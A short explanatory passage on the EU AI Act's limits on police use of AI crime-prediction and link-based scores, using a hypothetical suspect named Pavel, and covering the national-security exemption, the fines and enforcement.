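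However, the police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. They could not start with Pavel's score alone. If they had already found his van near the warehouse, they could probably use the score to support their assessment, and the Act doesn't specify how much weight they may then give the links.

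The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so an EU country's intelligence agency could run a program like SKYNET without breaking either ban. For systems that aren't exempt, breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, under penalty rules that took effect in August 2025. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and how they and the courts interpret "solely" will determine how much the crime-prediction ban restricts link-based scores.
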